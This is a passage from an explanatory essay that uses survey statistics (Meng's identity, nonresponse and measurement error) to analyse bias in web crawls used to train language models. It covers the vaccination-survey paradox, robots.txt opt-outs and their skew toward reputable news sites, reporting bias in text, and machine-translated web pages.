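Meng applied the identity to the 2016 presidential election, where the survey estimates could be checked against the result. In a large online survey of voters, the correlation between taking part and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. At that correlation, answers from 1 percent of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would estimate Trump's support about as accurately as a random sample of about 400. The usual margin of error would be far too narrow, because it is calculated as if the survey had 2.3 million independent answers.

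Random sampling works because it keeps the correlation ρ tiny. In a population of N pages, ρ² averages 1/(N − 1), so with 10 billion pages ρ is typically around 0.00001. If a crawler's ρ were 0.001, its error would be a hundred times the standard error of a random sample of the same size.

### A test with vaccination surveys

Researchers rarely know the true value for a whole population, but American health authorities counted Covid vaccinations. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared the count from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) with three online surveys that asked adults between January and May 2021 whether they had received a first dose.

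| Survey | Typical number of answers | Overestimate in May 2021 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4.2 |

At the end of May, the Facebook survey put vaccination at 70 percent, while the CDC's figure was 53, according to Harvard University's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). A random sample of nine people would typically have an error of about the same size, 17 points, since √(0.53 × 0.47 / 9) is 0.166. Bradley and colleagues likewise calculate that the survey was equivalent to a random sample of fewer than ten people in April. The Facebook survey's margins of error were too small to see on their chart, while those of the smaller Axios–Ipsos survey included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

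The Facebook survey recruited active Facebook users and weighted their answers by age and gender, but not by education. People without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, remained under-represented by nearly 20 percentage points. Axios–Ipsos used a panel recruited by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets to people without internet access.

Weighting explains only part of the difference. The Census survey weighted by education and race and was still far off. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one round of Axios–Ipsos using just the Facebook survey's variables, it overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey at that time. Most of the advantage therefore came from how Ipsos recruited people. But a small sample doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys they examined also missed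 the CDC's figure.

*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reports the same pattern in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents was less accurate than one with 2,700.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an earlier version of the American study, objects that Meng's framework leaves out errors other than sampling bias and can't be used to judge whether a survey is fit for tracking trends. The first objection is fair as a point about how to interpret ρ. Bradley and colleagues calculate ρ from the total error, so it would also include error from misleading questions, and they say that it then becomes a general index of data quality. On trends, both large surveys overestimated the rate of increase in vaccination as well as the level, because their bias grew as vaccination spread. A constant bias would have cancelled out in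 a comparison of two months.

### Why nobody can fill in the formula for the web

For the vaccination surveys, Bradley and colleagues knew every term in Meng's identity except ρ, so they could solve for it. For a web crawl, f is the number of pages fetched divided by the total number of pages on the web, and there is no usable count of that total. Common Crawl estimates that it covers 0.78 of eligible domains, but this can't be used as f because it counts domains rather than pages.

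The correlation, ρ, also can't be calculated from the crawl alone, because every page in it has R = 1 and correlation with a constant is undefined. Collecting more pages by the same rules doesn't help, since they would all have R = 1 too. Calculating ρ requires the true average over all pages, as the CDC had for adults, but that average is what the crawl is being used to estimate.

Each property also has its own ρ. A crawler's selection of pages could have almost no correlation with their length but a large one with whether they are in English. Finding little bias in one property is therefore weak evidence that there is little in another. Bradley and colleagues make the same argument about surveys. A bias in vaccination rates shows that the sample isn't representative in general, while seeing no bias in other answers may only mean that nobody has a figure to check them against.

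The remaining option is to try assumed values. If a crawl holds a tenth of the web and its preference for formal writing amounts to a ρ of 0.005, then by the table above it estimates how formal the web is about as accurately as a random sample of 4,400 pages. Although this calculation can't determine the true ρ, it can show that a claim about the web requires an implausibly small one.

### If more data keeps lowering the loss

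People who train language models have good reason to doubt that selection bias matters. Scaling laws, curves that researchers fit to many training runs, describe how a model's loss on held-out text falls as the model and its corpus grow. Those curves give no sign that a dataset of billions of pages is worth only as much as 400 randomly chosen pages.

The held-out text, however, usually comes from the same crawl and has passed the same filters. Suppose that half of the web's pages write "colour" and half "color", but the crawler's preferences produce a crawl in which only a quarter of the pages write "colour". Before training, a model that can't tell from the context which spelling is coming gives each a probability of 0.5, and its loss on that word is 0.69 on both the crawl and the web. Training moves the probability of "colour" towards 0.25. The loss on held-out pages from the crawl falls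 to 0.56, while the loss on the web rises to 0.84. A developer who measures only the loss on the crawl sees steady improvement, and a larger crawl with the same bias would bring the model closer to 0.25.

The low loss measures only how well the model predicts text from the crawl. This is like splitting the Facebook respondents in two and finding that one half predicts the other's vaccination rate almost perfectly. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), which studies passively collected data from complex social systems, similarly concludes that adding more data is a very inefficient way to correct flaws in sampling.

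A larger sample can reduce the effects of bias in a language model in a way that it can't in a survey. A poll estimates one average, and under-representing a group distorts that average however large the sample. A language model makes a separate prediction for each context, and the context often indicates what kind of page the text comes from. After "the harbour at dawn was the", a capable model will give "colour" a higher probability than "color", even if "color" is three times as common overall. To learn this, the model needs enough British pages, whatever their share of the total, and a crawl ten times as large with the same bias has ten times as many. Size can therefore make up for under-representation where the context gives enough information about the kind of page. It can't make up for kinds of writing that the crawler has no chance of fetching, because a larger crawl under the same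 rules won't contain them either.

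## What is lost when sites refuse or block the crawler?

A crawler can select a page but fail to get its text. As in a survey, this nonresponse can be a refusal, a failure to make contact or a partial response.

A site's owner can refuse a crawler by barring it in a robots.txt file, asking an archive to leave the site out, or forbidding crawling in the terms of service. Noncontact happens when a server is down or too slow, or when a content delivery network (a company that delivers a site's pages to visitors) turns the crawler away. The crawler may receive the same error in each case, so researchers can't always tell from its logs whether anybody meant to refuse.

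A partial response is a page that arrives without most of its text. A paywall may let through only the first paragraph, or the text may load only when a browser runs the page's JavaScript. Some paywalls send the whole article and then hide it with a script, so a crawler that doesn't run scripts still gets the full text.

Site owners can legitimately refuse a crawler, as people can refuse a survey, but refusals change the make-up of the text that remains.

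### How a crawler reads robots.txt

Since 1994, site owners have been able to put a text file called robots.txt at the root of their site, with rules for crawlers. A short one might look like this:

```
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /calendar/
```

A crawler downloads this file first and checks it for rules listed under its own name. CCBot is Common Crawl's crawler, and the slash stands for the whole site, so CCBot fetches no pages. The asterisk covers every other crawler, and those may fetch all pages outside the calendar. If a site has no robots.txt file, the standard allows crawlers to assume there are no restrictions.

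Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, so *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) separates such voluntary signals from network-level blocks, which do prevent access. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) reports a six-month test of crawler visits to two sites, one that barred all crawlers with an asterisk and one that named each AI crawler. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) reports a test with increasingly strict rules, in which bots were most likely to obey a request to slow down. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites both studies as finding that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl complied. But *terms.txt* (2026) cites a case from August 2025 in which the network provider Cloudflare caught the AI search company Perplexity fetching pages under undeclared names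 from sites that had barred its crawler.

### When refusals cause bias

The formula for missing units in the first section treats each unit as either observed or missing. Survey statisticians also use a version in which each unit has a chance of responding. Let p be a site's chance of being collected, p̄ the average of p over all sites, and y whatever we want to measure. Averaged over many crawls, the error has the same form as in Meng's identity, with each site's chance of collection in place of whether the crawler collected it:

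bias ≈ [mean(py) − p̄ × mean(y)] / p̄ = cov(p, y) / p̄

The covariance is zero if p is unrelated to y, and positive if sites with a high y are easier to collect.

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared news sites that the organisation Media Bias/Fact Check rates as reputable with sites it rates as sources of misinformation. In May 2025, 48.3 percent of the reputable sites barred CCBot, compared with 3.1 percent of the misinformation sites. Suppose a country has 800 reliable and 200 unreliable news sites that refuse at these rates, and that the crawler collects all the others:

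| Sites | Number | Chance of collection (p) | Collected on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 800 | 0.52 | 416 |
| Unreliable | 200 | 0.97 | 194 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.61 | 610 |

Unreliable sites make up 20 percent of the country's news sites but 31.8 percent (194/610) of those collected. To get this difference from the formula, let y be 1 for an unreliable site and 0 for a reliable one. The mean of py is 0.2 × 0.97 = 0.194, so the covariance is 0.194 − 0.61 × 0.2 = 0.072. Dividing by 0.61 gives a bias of 0.118, or 11.8 percentage points.

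If 48 percent of each group refused, the crawl would lose 480 sites instead of 390 but have no bias. In September 2023, when 4.8 percent of the reputable sites and 1.0 percent of the misinformation sites barred CCBot, the bias in this example would have been less than one percentage point.

### The audit of 2024

OpenAI announced its crawler, GPTBot, in August 2023 and told site owners how to block it. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) published the first large study of what followed, *Consent in Crisis*. They sampled domains from C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three corpora made from Common Crawl. They took the 2,000 domains with the most tokens in each corpus, about 3,950 different domains in total, and added a random 10,000 from the 10.1 million domains that appear in all three. They then used the Internet Archive's copies to reconstruct each domain's robots.txt file and terms of service,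 month by month, from January 2016 to April 2024.

A domain's tokens counted as restricted if its robots.txt file barred any of seven organisations' crawlers from the whole site. About 1 percent of each corpus was restricted in mid-2023, and 5 to 7 percent by April 2024. Among the largest domains, the share rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent in a year. For news sites in that group, it rose from 3 to nearly 45 percent. Small sites mostly didn't refuse. In the random sample, 3.4 percent of domains had a restrictive robots.txt file, compared with 26.5 percent of the largest domains.

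Terms of service were stricter than robots.txt files. Sites whose terms restrict crawling or the use of their data supplied 45 to 55 percent of tokens. These terms often contradicted the site's own robots.txt file, and most crawlers don't heed them. Some owners also named the wrong crawler in robots.txt. On 4.5 percent of sites, the file barred names that Anthropic says it doesn't use but omitted ClaudeBot, the name it does use.

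These percentages overstate what Common Crawl would miss, because a domain counts as restricted if it bars any one of the seven. Among C4's largest domains, sites barring OpenAI held 25.9 percent of tokens, and sites barring Common Crawl held 13.3 percent. The restricted text was still in the corpora, since C4 comes from a crawl of April 2019, so Longpre and colleagues measured how much a new crawl of the same sites would lose.

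### Refusals in 2025 and 2026

By September 2025, 9.5 percent of the million most-visited sites barred CCBot and 10.6 percent barred GPTBot, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. A quarter of the top thousand barred GPTBot. Among news outlets, 55.4 percent of those rated high for factual reporting barred it, compared with 3.7 percent of those rated low. Few shops refuse. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti put the rate at 4.0 percent, and *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports less than 10 percent for top retailers.

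Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found a similar gap. Between September 2023 and May 2025, the share of reputable sites barring at least one AI crawler rose from 23 to nearly 60 percent, while the share of misinformation sites doing so rose from 4.6 to 9.2 percent. Popularity alone didn't explain the difference. Both studies take their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which mostly covers English-language sites, so they support each other less than they appear to.

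Network-level blocking of ClaudeBot, by contrast, was about equally common among the reputable sites and the others. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each home page under a neutral name and then as ClaudeBot, and 24.8 percent of the reputable sites and 25.6 percent of the others answered only the first request. This blocking would keep ClaudeBot from many pages in both groups but hardly change the balance between them.

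It is harder to show that refusals have already changed training corpora. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the parts of FineWeb, a filtered English corpus, that come from crawls in 2020 and 2025. The share of tokens from outlets with a high factual rating fell from 0.46 to 0.26 percent, but they don't claim that refusals caused this. In *Infini-News*, Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026) processed all of Common Crawl's separate news archive. It peaked at 18.1 million articles in November 2022 and has shrunk since. They suggest that rules against CCBot may explain the drop from 2023 on. The peak came nine months before OpenAI announced GPTBot, so something else probably contributed.

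Most of this research covers popular sites or news. The best evidence on ordinary sites is *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026), which audited 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026. The share that opted out of AI training in some machine-readable or written form ranged from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic.

Lawenda's lists of sites came from Common Crawl, and a site that bars CCBot is likely to be missing from them. Counting opt-outs from these lists is like estimating how many people refuse surveys by asking the people who answered one. To measure how many opt-outs were missing, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry, which publishes its full list, and estimated that the Common Crawl list misses about a third of Slovak opt-outs.

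### Who decides to refuse

When a site's owner refuses the crawler, the refusal covers everyone who has written there. Longpre and colleagues estimate that sites that mainly host their users' writing supply roughly 28 percent of C4's tokens and 40 percent of RefinedWeb's. If a forum's owner bars the crawler, the dataset loses posts even from members who would have agreed to the crawling. Members who object have no say when the owner allows it, because, as *Yes, But Not Always* (2026) points out, rights holders can't always influence the robots.txt file.

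Often the site's owner didn't choose the opt-out. Lawenda compared robots.txt files with the templates of companies that build and host websites, and found that the companies' defaults accounted for 78 percent of Czech opt-outs and 71 percent of Slovak ones, but only 15 to 20 percent in the other three countries. Owners seldom change these defaults. When a company turns the opt-out on from the start, 60 to 95 percent of its sites have it, compared with at most 2.1 percent when owners must turn it on themselves. Most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs come from a single online shop platform, so they are weak evidence of what Czech and Slovak writers want.

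Cloudflare can change far more sites at once. In July 2026 it gave all customers separate controls for search, AI agents and training (*Your site, your rules*, 2026). It planned to block training crawlers by default on pages with advertisements, starting on 15 September (Constantin, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*, 2026). It also began writing customers' robots.txt files from their settings (Rijo, *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*, 2026).

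A default of this kind makes p depend on how a page earns money. In the corpora that Longpre and colleagues audited, sites with advertisements supplied 24 to 45 percent of tokens. If many of these sites keep the default, a larger share of the text in new crawls will come from companies, universities and public bodies, even if writers' views on AI stay the same.

### Refusing one crawler or one use

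A site can also refuse one crawler and admit another. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, among others, admit OpenAI's crawlers but bar other popular AI crawlers. They attribute this to licensing agreements. A site's p therefore depends on the crawler, and a bias measured in Common Crawl may not hold for the data of a company that pays publishers. Survey institutes similarly offer money to people who would otherwise refuse.

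Other owners object to a use of their pages rather than to a company. This is hard to express in a robots.txt file because its rules name crawlers, and some crawlers collect pages for both search and training. An owner who bars one of these to prevent training may also drop out of search results. *terms.txt* attributes more than a third of classified crawler requests to such mixed-use bots. In *Have it both ways* (2026), Cloudflare announced a setting that disallows training while keeping the site in search. Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Google and Apple honour these opt-outs, but that Bing's support for them in robots.txt was still pending in September 2026. Manic (2026) objects in *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point* that Cloudflare's three settings don't let owners set a separate policy for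 each crawler.

Newer standards let site owners specify which uses they refuse. Content Signals, which Cloudflare introduced in 2025, adds a line such as "ai-train=no" to robots.txt. The TDM Reservation Protocol lets owners reserve the right to mine text and data, either in a file or in the page itself. Lawenda found that Content Signals account for 81 percent of Czech opt-outs, again mainly through platform defaults, while the TDM protocol accounts for less than 2 percent in every country. A crawler can still fetch a page with either signal, much as a survey respondent can answer every question but forbid one use of the answers. The text is lost only if a corpus builder checks for the signal and removes the page.

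### Withdrawing pages after the crawl

Site owners who refuse the crawler today may have allowed it for years. In April 2026, 20 publishers that had opted out of Common Crawl's archive, including CNN and NBC, pressed Common Crawl to honour requests to remove their content, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). Common Crawl now publishes a list of all the legal opt-out requests it has received. The trade publication Press Gazette reports that the list includes requests from the BBC, the *Guardian* and the *Financial Times*.

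Sources disagree about how much old text Common Crawl has removed. In December 2024, its lawyer told a Danish publishers' group that about half of the group's members' content had been removed. But PPC Land reports that an investigation by *The Atlantic* found that none of the archive's content files appeared to have changed since 2016. Common Crawl replies that it has made the requested changes as far as technically possible. According to Search Engine Journal, it says that it filters the addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools. If the old files are intact, a builder who processes whole archive files will still get these articles, but one who looks up pages through the index will miss them.

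Some model builders apply current refusals to old crawls. For the Swiss language model Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2025) went through all crawls since 2013 and removed every site that currently bars AI crawlers. English lost more than other languages, and most of the remaining losses were in major European languages, so the removal slightly reduced the dominance of the best-represented languages.

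Builders must also decide how to treat sites whose robots.txt file is missing or not on record. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a French-led project that dropped pages from sites that barred CCBot and from sites with no robots.txt file. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that, in one large collection of images and text, removing known refusals would discard about 2 percent of the data, whereas keeping only domains whose robots.txt files were already on record would discard about 96 percent.

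### Training with and without the refused text

Corpus builders can often test what difference the refusing sites would have made, because old crawls contain pages from sites that refuse now. A survey institute can't run this test because it can't interview the people who refused. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) ran it by training otherwise identical models on two versions of FineWeb-Edu, one complete and one without sites that barred AI crawlers in January 2025. The second version had 8 percent fewer tokens.

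The missing-units formula implies that removing 8 percent of tokens can't shift any kind of text's share of the corpus by more than 8 percentage points. Fan and colleagues found only small shifts, away from news and science and toward personal blogs. These small shifts are consistent with the large bias in the example of the 1,000 news sites. News is a small part of the corpus, so refusals can change which news it contains without much changing the corpus as a whole.

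They first trained models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. Over ten general tests, the model with the refused text averaged 42.5 percent and the model without it averaged 42.8. The second model leads only because of one test, Winogrande, and trails by 0.3 points when that test is excluded. Removing a further 1,158 news publishers, another 4 percent of tokens, gave an average of 42.6. But a difference may not show up in models this small. On a test of common sense with five options per question, the first two models both scored about 20 percent, no better than guessing.

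In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the refused text and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without one type of refused text:

| Refused text added | Test | Score without (%) | Score with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Questions from Reuters articles | 65.1 | 64.6 |
| News | Facts that change over time | 52.8 | 54.1 |
| Medicine | Biomedical research questions | 61.4 | 63.0 |
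| Medicine | Health and science claims | 44.5 | 46.9 |
| Maths and science | School and college science | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Only medicine improved on both of its tests, gaining 1.6 points on the biomedical test and 2.4 on the test of health and science claims. Adding unrelated text moved those scores by at most 0.2 and 1.1 points, so the gains are probably real but not large. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens in total, the medical text raised one score by 0.6 points and lowered the other by 0.4.

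The experiment doesn't measure the effect of all refusals. Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt at the time of each crawl, so pages already disallowed were in neither version. It also couldn't test the loss of future articles, which may matter more for news than the loss of old ones.

Text from sites that refuse the crawler also enters the corpus through other sites. In the complete corpus, 0.354 percent of documents shared a run of 50 words with a *New York Times* article. After Fan and colleagues removed the refusing sites, 0.267 percent still did, and many of the matches they inspected were republished articles. They think this is one reason removing news made so little difference. A story that dozens of sites reprint will stay in the corpus if its publisher refuses, but a local paper's report on a council meeting probably won't, and none of these tests includes questions about council meetings.

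## What does the text on a page measure?

Even if every local paper allowed the crawler and a corpus contained a report on every council meeting, the corpus would still give a distorted picture of what councils do, because reporters write about the disputes and leave out most of the routine votes. In survey terms, this difference between the reports and what councils do is measurement error.

A survey institute decides what it wants to know and asks people about it, whereas a web page's author chose the subject without being asked anything. A page therefore has no measurement error until somebody uses it to measure something. For example, a paid review that calls a noisy hotel quiet is false as evidence about the hotel and the reviewer's opinion, but accurate as an example of how people write paid reviews.

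Text can also mislead when everything in it is true. *Assessing socio-economic climate impacts from text data* (2026) warns that researchers who count the effects of extreme weather in news archives can find a rising trend just because the archives have grown. If floods appear in 1 percent of articles every year and the number of articles doubles, the number of articles about floods doubles too.

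### Text as a record of the world

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" appeared 369,000 times and "was on time" 24,000 times. Gordon and Van Durme call this reporting bias, a mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them.

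They also compared mentions of crashes with American accident statistics for 2006. The last column here divides one by the other:

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The text also covers other years and countries, so the last column is useful only for comparing the rows. Per crash, people mentioned plane crashes about 18,000 times as often as car crashes.

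Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for reporting bias. People leave out what their readers already know, which the philosopher Paul Grice described as a rule of conversation, and they prefer subjects that interest others. Writers therefore change the ratio between two kinds of event, just as the quality filter changed the ratio of informal to formal pages. If the units were events instead of pages, reporting bias would count as selection error.

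*Express Your Doubts* (2025) illustrates what this means for a language model with a coin. Suppose someone reports every head from a fair coin but only half of the tails. Two thirds of the reports are then heads, so a model that fits the text perfectly will give heads a probability of two thirds. Correcting this requires knowing how often the person leaves out tails, just as weighting a sample requires knowing the inclusion probabilities.

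A survey institute can ask about the obvious. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, tested how much difference asking makes by having people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from COCO, a widely used set of captioned images, 2% of captions mentioned something absent and 2% mentioned what came before or after. When the instructions asked for both, the shares rose to 52% and 44%.

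COCO's instructions told people not to describe the past or future, which explains part of the second increase. But two other sets of instructions asked about numbers and positions instead, and one produced no captions about time while the other produced only one. People who caption images on the web get no instructions. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.1 percent of LAION's roughly 2 billion captions describe where things are in relation to each other.

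### Can models learn what people leave out?

Text does contain indirect evidence of obvious facts. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. A model could learn these facts from such sentences even if nobody states them directly.

Early language models were bad at estimating how often things happen. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) used BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 to estimate how often people do various things, and compared the estimates with the actual frequencies. All three models were less accurate than simple word counts, and they exaggerated rare events such as dying even more than the text did.

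Larger models did much better on colours. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, note that "green banana" is more common in books than "yellow banana". They tested models on 198 objects that have one typical colour. The colour mentioned most often with each object in books was the typical one for 44 percent of the objects. After seeing five examples, the smallest version of GPT-3 named the typical colour for 20 percent and the largest for 82 percent. One possible reason is that the question contained the word "most", and people seldom write about unusual colours after such words.

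Judging how common an event is may be harder. *Shades of Zero* (2025) argues that reporting bias should mainly make it hard to tell likely events from unlikely ones, since people who write about real events don't report impossible ones. Consistent with this, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) found in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* that the 35 models they tested were worse at telling typical events from unusual ones than from impossible ones.

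But reporting bias can't explain all their results. Some pairs set an unlikely event, such as a car getting a parking ticket from "the explorer", against an impossible one, such as the car getting it from "the brake". Every model preferred the impossible version in at least half of these pairs, probably because its words were more closely related, as brakes are to cars.

*Hey, guess what* (Chi, Choi and colleagues, October 2026) tested 28 combinations of models and methods. The questions included how likely people who thank their boss are to mean it, or to be in tears. The paper measured agreement with human answers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched on, scored above 0.4 for both typical and unusual events. Each human answer was the majority view of three Americans, so some of the disagreement is probably noise in the human answers.

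A wrong answer also doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that 12 models often overlooked unstated requirements, such as needing to bring the car to a car wash. Yet the models could often supply the missing fact when the researchers asked differently.

Tracing a model's mistake to its training text is harder still. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) found that two models' forecasts for armed conflicts varied with how much media attention each conflict received. Without access to the training data, the study could not show that the attention caused the variation.

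### Text as a record of opinion

A survey counts each person once, or with a known weight, but on a website people count as often as they post. Pew Research Center (2021) studied a representative sample of American adults on Twitter for three months. The most active quarter wrote 97 percent of the sample's tweets, including replies and retweets. The median person in that quarter tweeted 65 times a month, while the median person among the rest did not tweet. A later Pew study found a similar pattern on TikTok, where the most active quarter of American adult users made 98 percent of the public videos, according to The Hill's *One-fourth of TikTok users responsible for nearly all content*.

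With Twitter's figures, the average active user writes (97/25) / (3/75) = 97 times as many tweets as the average other user. Suppose that 60 percent of the active quarter support a new law, compared with 40 percent of the rest. Support among all users is then 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 40 = 45 percent. If people tweet their honest views of the law, and the active quarter also writes 97 percent of the tweets about it, the share of those tweets that support the law is 0.97 × 60 + 0.03 × 40 = 59.4 percent.

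Every tweet in this example accurately records its author's opinion. The 14.4-point error comes from who posts, so in survey terms it resembles selection error or nonresponse. Counting each author once would reduce the error, but no weighting can recover the views of people who posted nothing.

This inequality seems to be lasting. Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, found it on X (formerly Twitter), YouTube and Gab, with only modest changes over time. Their data include only users who posted, which probably understates the inequality among all users. None of these figures applies directly to a web crawl, which also contains shops, newspapers and many pages with no named author.

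Even people who post may not write what they think. They have an audience, so they may keep an unpopular opinion to themselves, or avoid a subject because they fear that a moderator will ban them. In interviews, some respondents give the answer they consider respectable, which methodologists call social desirability bias. Sen and colleagues see an advantage in online posts here, because people who post usually don't know that a researcher will study them.

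Survey researchers can estimate social desirability bias by randomly assigning half of a sample to an interviewer and half to a private questionnaire, then comparing the answers. They cannot use this method on web text because they cannot randomly assign the people who write it to write in private.

The pressure on authors also differs between countries. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, found that models are more favourable to governments when responding in the languages of countries with less media freedom, and traced this to their training data. Training text from those countries may be a poor guide to what people there believe.

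### Text as a record of human language

Someone who studies how people write can use false and insincere pages, as long as people wrote them. But machines were already producing much of the web's text before ChatGPT. The main evidence is *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024), by researchers mostly at Amazon.

They started from pairs of sentences in two languages that appeared to mean the same thing. Software had found these pairs in 32 Common Crawl releases from December 2017 to February 2020. They then joined the pairs into groups, so that an English sentence with a Spanish match and a Portuguese match made a group of three. This produced 2.2 billion groups, with 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

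Of these sentences, 57.1 percent belonged to groups of three or more languages. That is a share of the sentences that had a translation, not of the whole web. In those crawls, 9.4 percent of unique English sentences and 17.5 percent of unique French sentences had a translation. These figures count originals as well as translations.

The evidence that machines did the translating is indirect. A program that estimates translation quality gave sentences in groups of two an average score of 74.5, and those in groups of eight or more 68.3. Groups averaged 8.6 languages for the ten languages with the least text and 4.0 for the ten with the most. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large part of the web in languages with little text.

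The kind of text also changed with the size of the group. Linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic, and the share about conversation and opinion rose from 22.5 percent in groups of two to 40.1 percent in groups of eight or more. When Thompson and colleagues looked up a sample of these sentences, most came from low-effort articles, such as six tips for new boat owners. They suspect someone produced the articles in English to earn advertising money and then translated them in bulk. A smaller language can therefore end up with many pages on topics that none of its speakers chose.

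These figures could be too high because the matching software rates machine translations as closer to the original than human ones, and because the crawler can follow links from a page to its translations. The crawls are also old, and nobody seems to have repeated the count on newer ones. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of pages now contain AI text, but this is a different measure because it includes pages that were never translated.

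Search-engine spam raises a similar problem, even when a person writes it. A page that repeats "cheap flights to Rome" forty times shows what its author expected a search engine to rank highly, but it is a poor guide to how people normally write about flights.

### Ineligible pages or false readings?

A machine-written page could be an ineligible unit, like a shop in a list of private telephone numbers. That would make it overcoverage. Or it could be an eligible unit with the wrong value recorded, like an answer that an interviewer misheard, which would make it measurement error. The answer depends on the target population:

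| Target | Article generated by AI without human input | Person's own post, reworded by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pages on the open web | No error | No error |
| Human writing | Overcoverage | Measurement error in the wording |
| Speakers' opinions | Overcoverage | Measurement error if the opinion changes |
| Facts of the world | Measurement error if a statement is false | Measurement error if a statement is false |

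Machine translation can lead to either coverage error or measurement error. A bulk translation of an English advertisement into Swahili is overcoverage if the target is what Swahili speakers write. If a Swahili speaker drafts a post in English and has software translate it, the author belongs to the target population and only the wording is in doubt. The boundary between the two errors is a matter of judgement, because at some point a heavily reworded post stops being the person's own writing.

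The two errors require different remedies. Suppose a corpus in a small language has 100 pages. Local people wrote 50 of them unaided and 20 with help from AI, and the other 30 are bulk translations of English advertisements. If the target is local people's opinions, deleting the 30 translations removes the overcoverage. A filter that deletes every page with machine-written text would also remove the 20 pages written with AI help, which are 29 percent of the pages by local people. If people who find writing difficult use AI more, the filter would mostly exclude them. A survey institute could call the 20 people who used AI and ask them again, but a corpus builder can only keep or drop their pages.

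### Checking a measurement without knowing the truth

Survey methodologists distinguish reliability, which means that repeated measurements agree, from validity, which means that they measure the right thing. We can write any measurement as:

recorded value = true value + bias + noise

Suppose two people each rate how formal a page is, with the same bias. Subtracting one rating from the other cancels the true value and the bias, leaving only the difference between their noise. If the noise in the two ratings is independent and equally large, the noise variance of a single rating is half the variance of this difference over many pages. We can therefore check reliability without knowing any true values. But, as with the judges in Messing's scheme, this check can't detect a mistake that both people make, such as taking old-fashioned spelling for formality.

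Checking validity requires a true value, and most of a corpus, including jokes and poems, has none. Even for facts, Gordon and Van Durme point out that a full account of reporting bias would require real-world frequencies for everything one hopes to learn from text. Researchers have these frequencies for only a few subjects and sometimes have to collect them. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) asked people about the colours of objects because answers taken from Wikipedia would also have had reporting bias.

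In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested language models against ten datasets about the American population, mostly from government agencies. They asked the models questions such as how likely it is that a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana. A score of 0 meant no better than uninformed guessing, and 100 meant as close to the data as sampling error allows. The best average score for an open model was 41 on questions about one characteristic, such as age, and 33 on questions that combined several.

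Plečko and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on a subset of the harder questions. Giving the national average for every group would have scored 46 on these questions, and no model did much better. The low scores don't show that the training text was wrong, since a model can fail to learn from accurate tables. The "true" values are also uncertain, because several come from surveys, and some people who have used marijuana won't admit it to an interviewer.

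## What do text extraction, language identification and deduplication get wrong?

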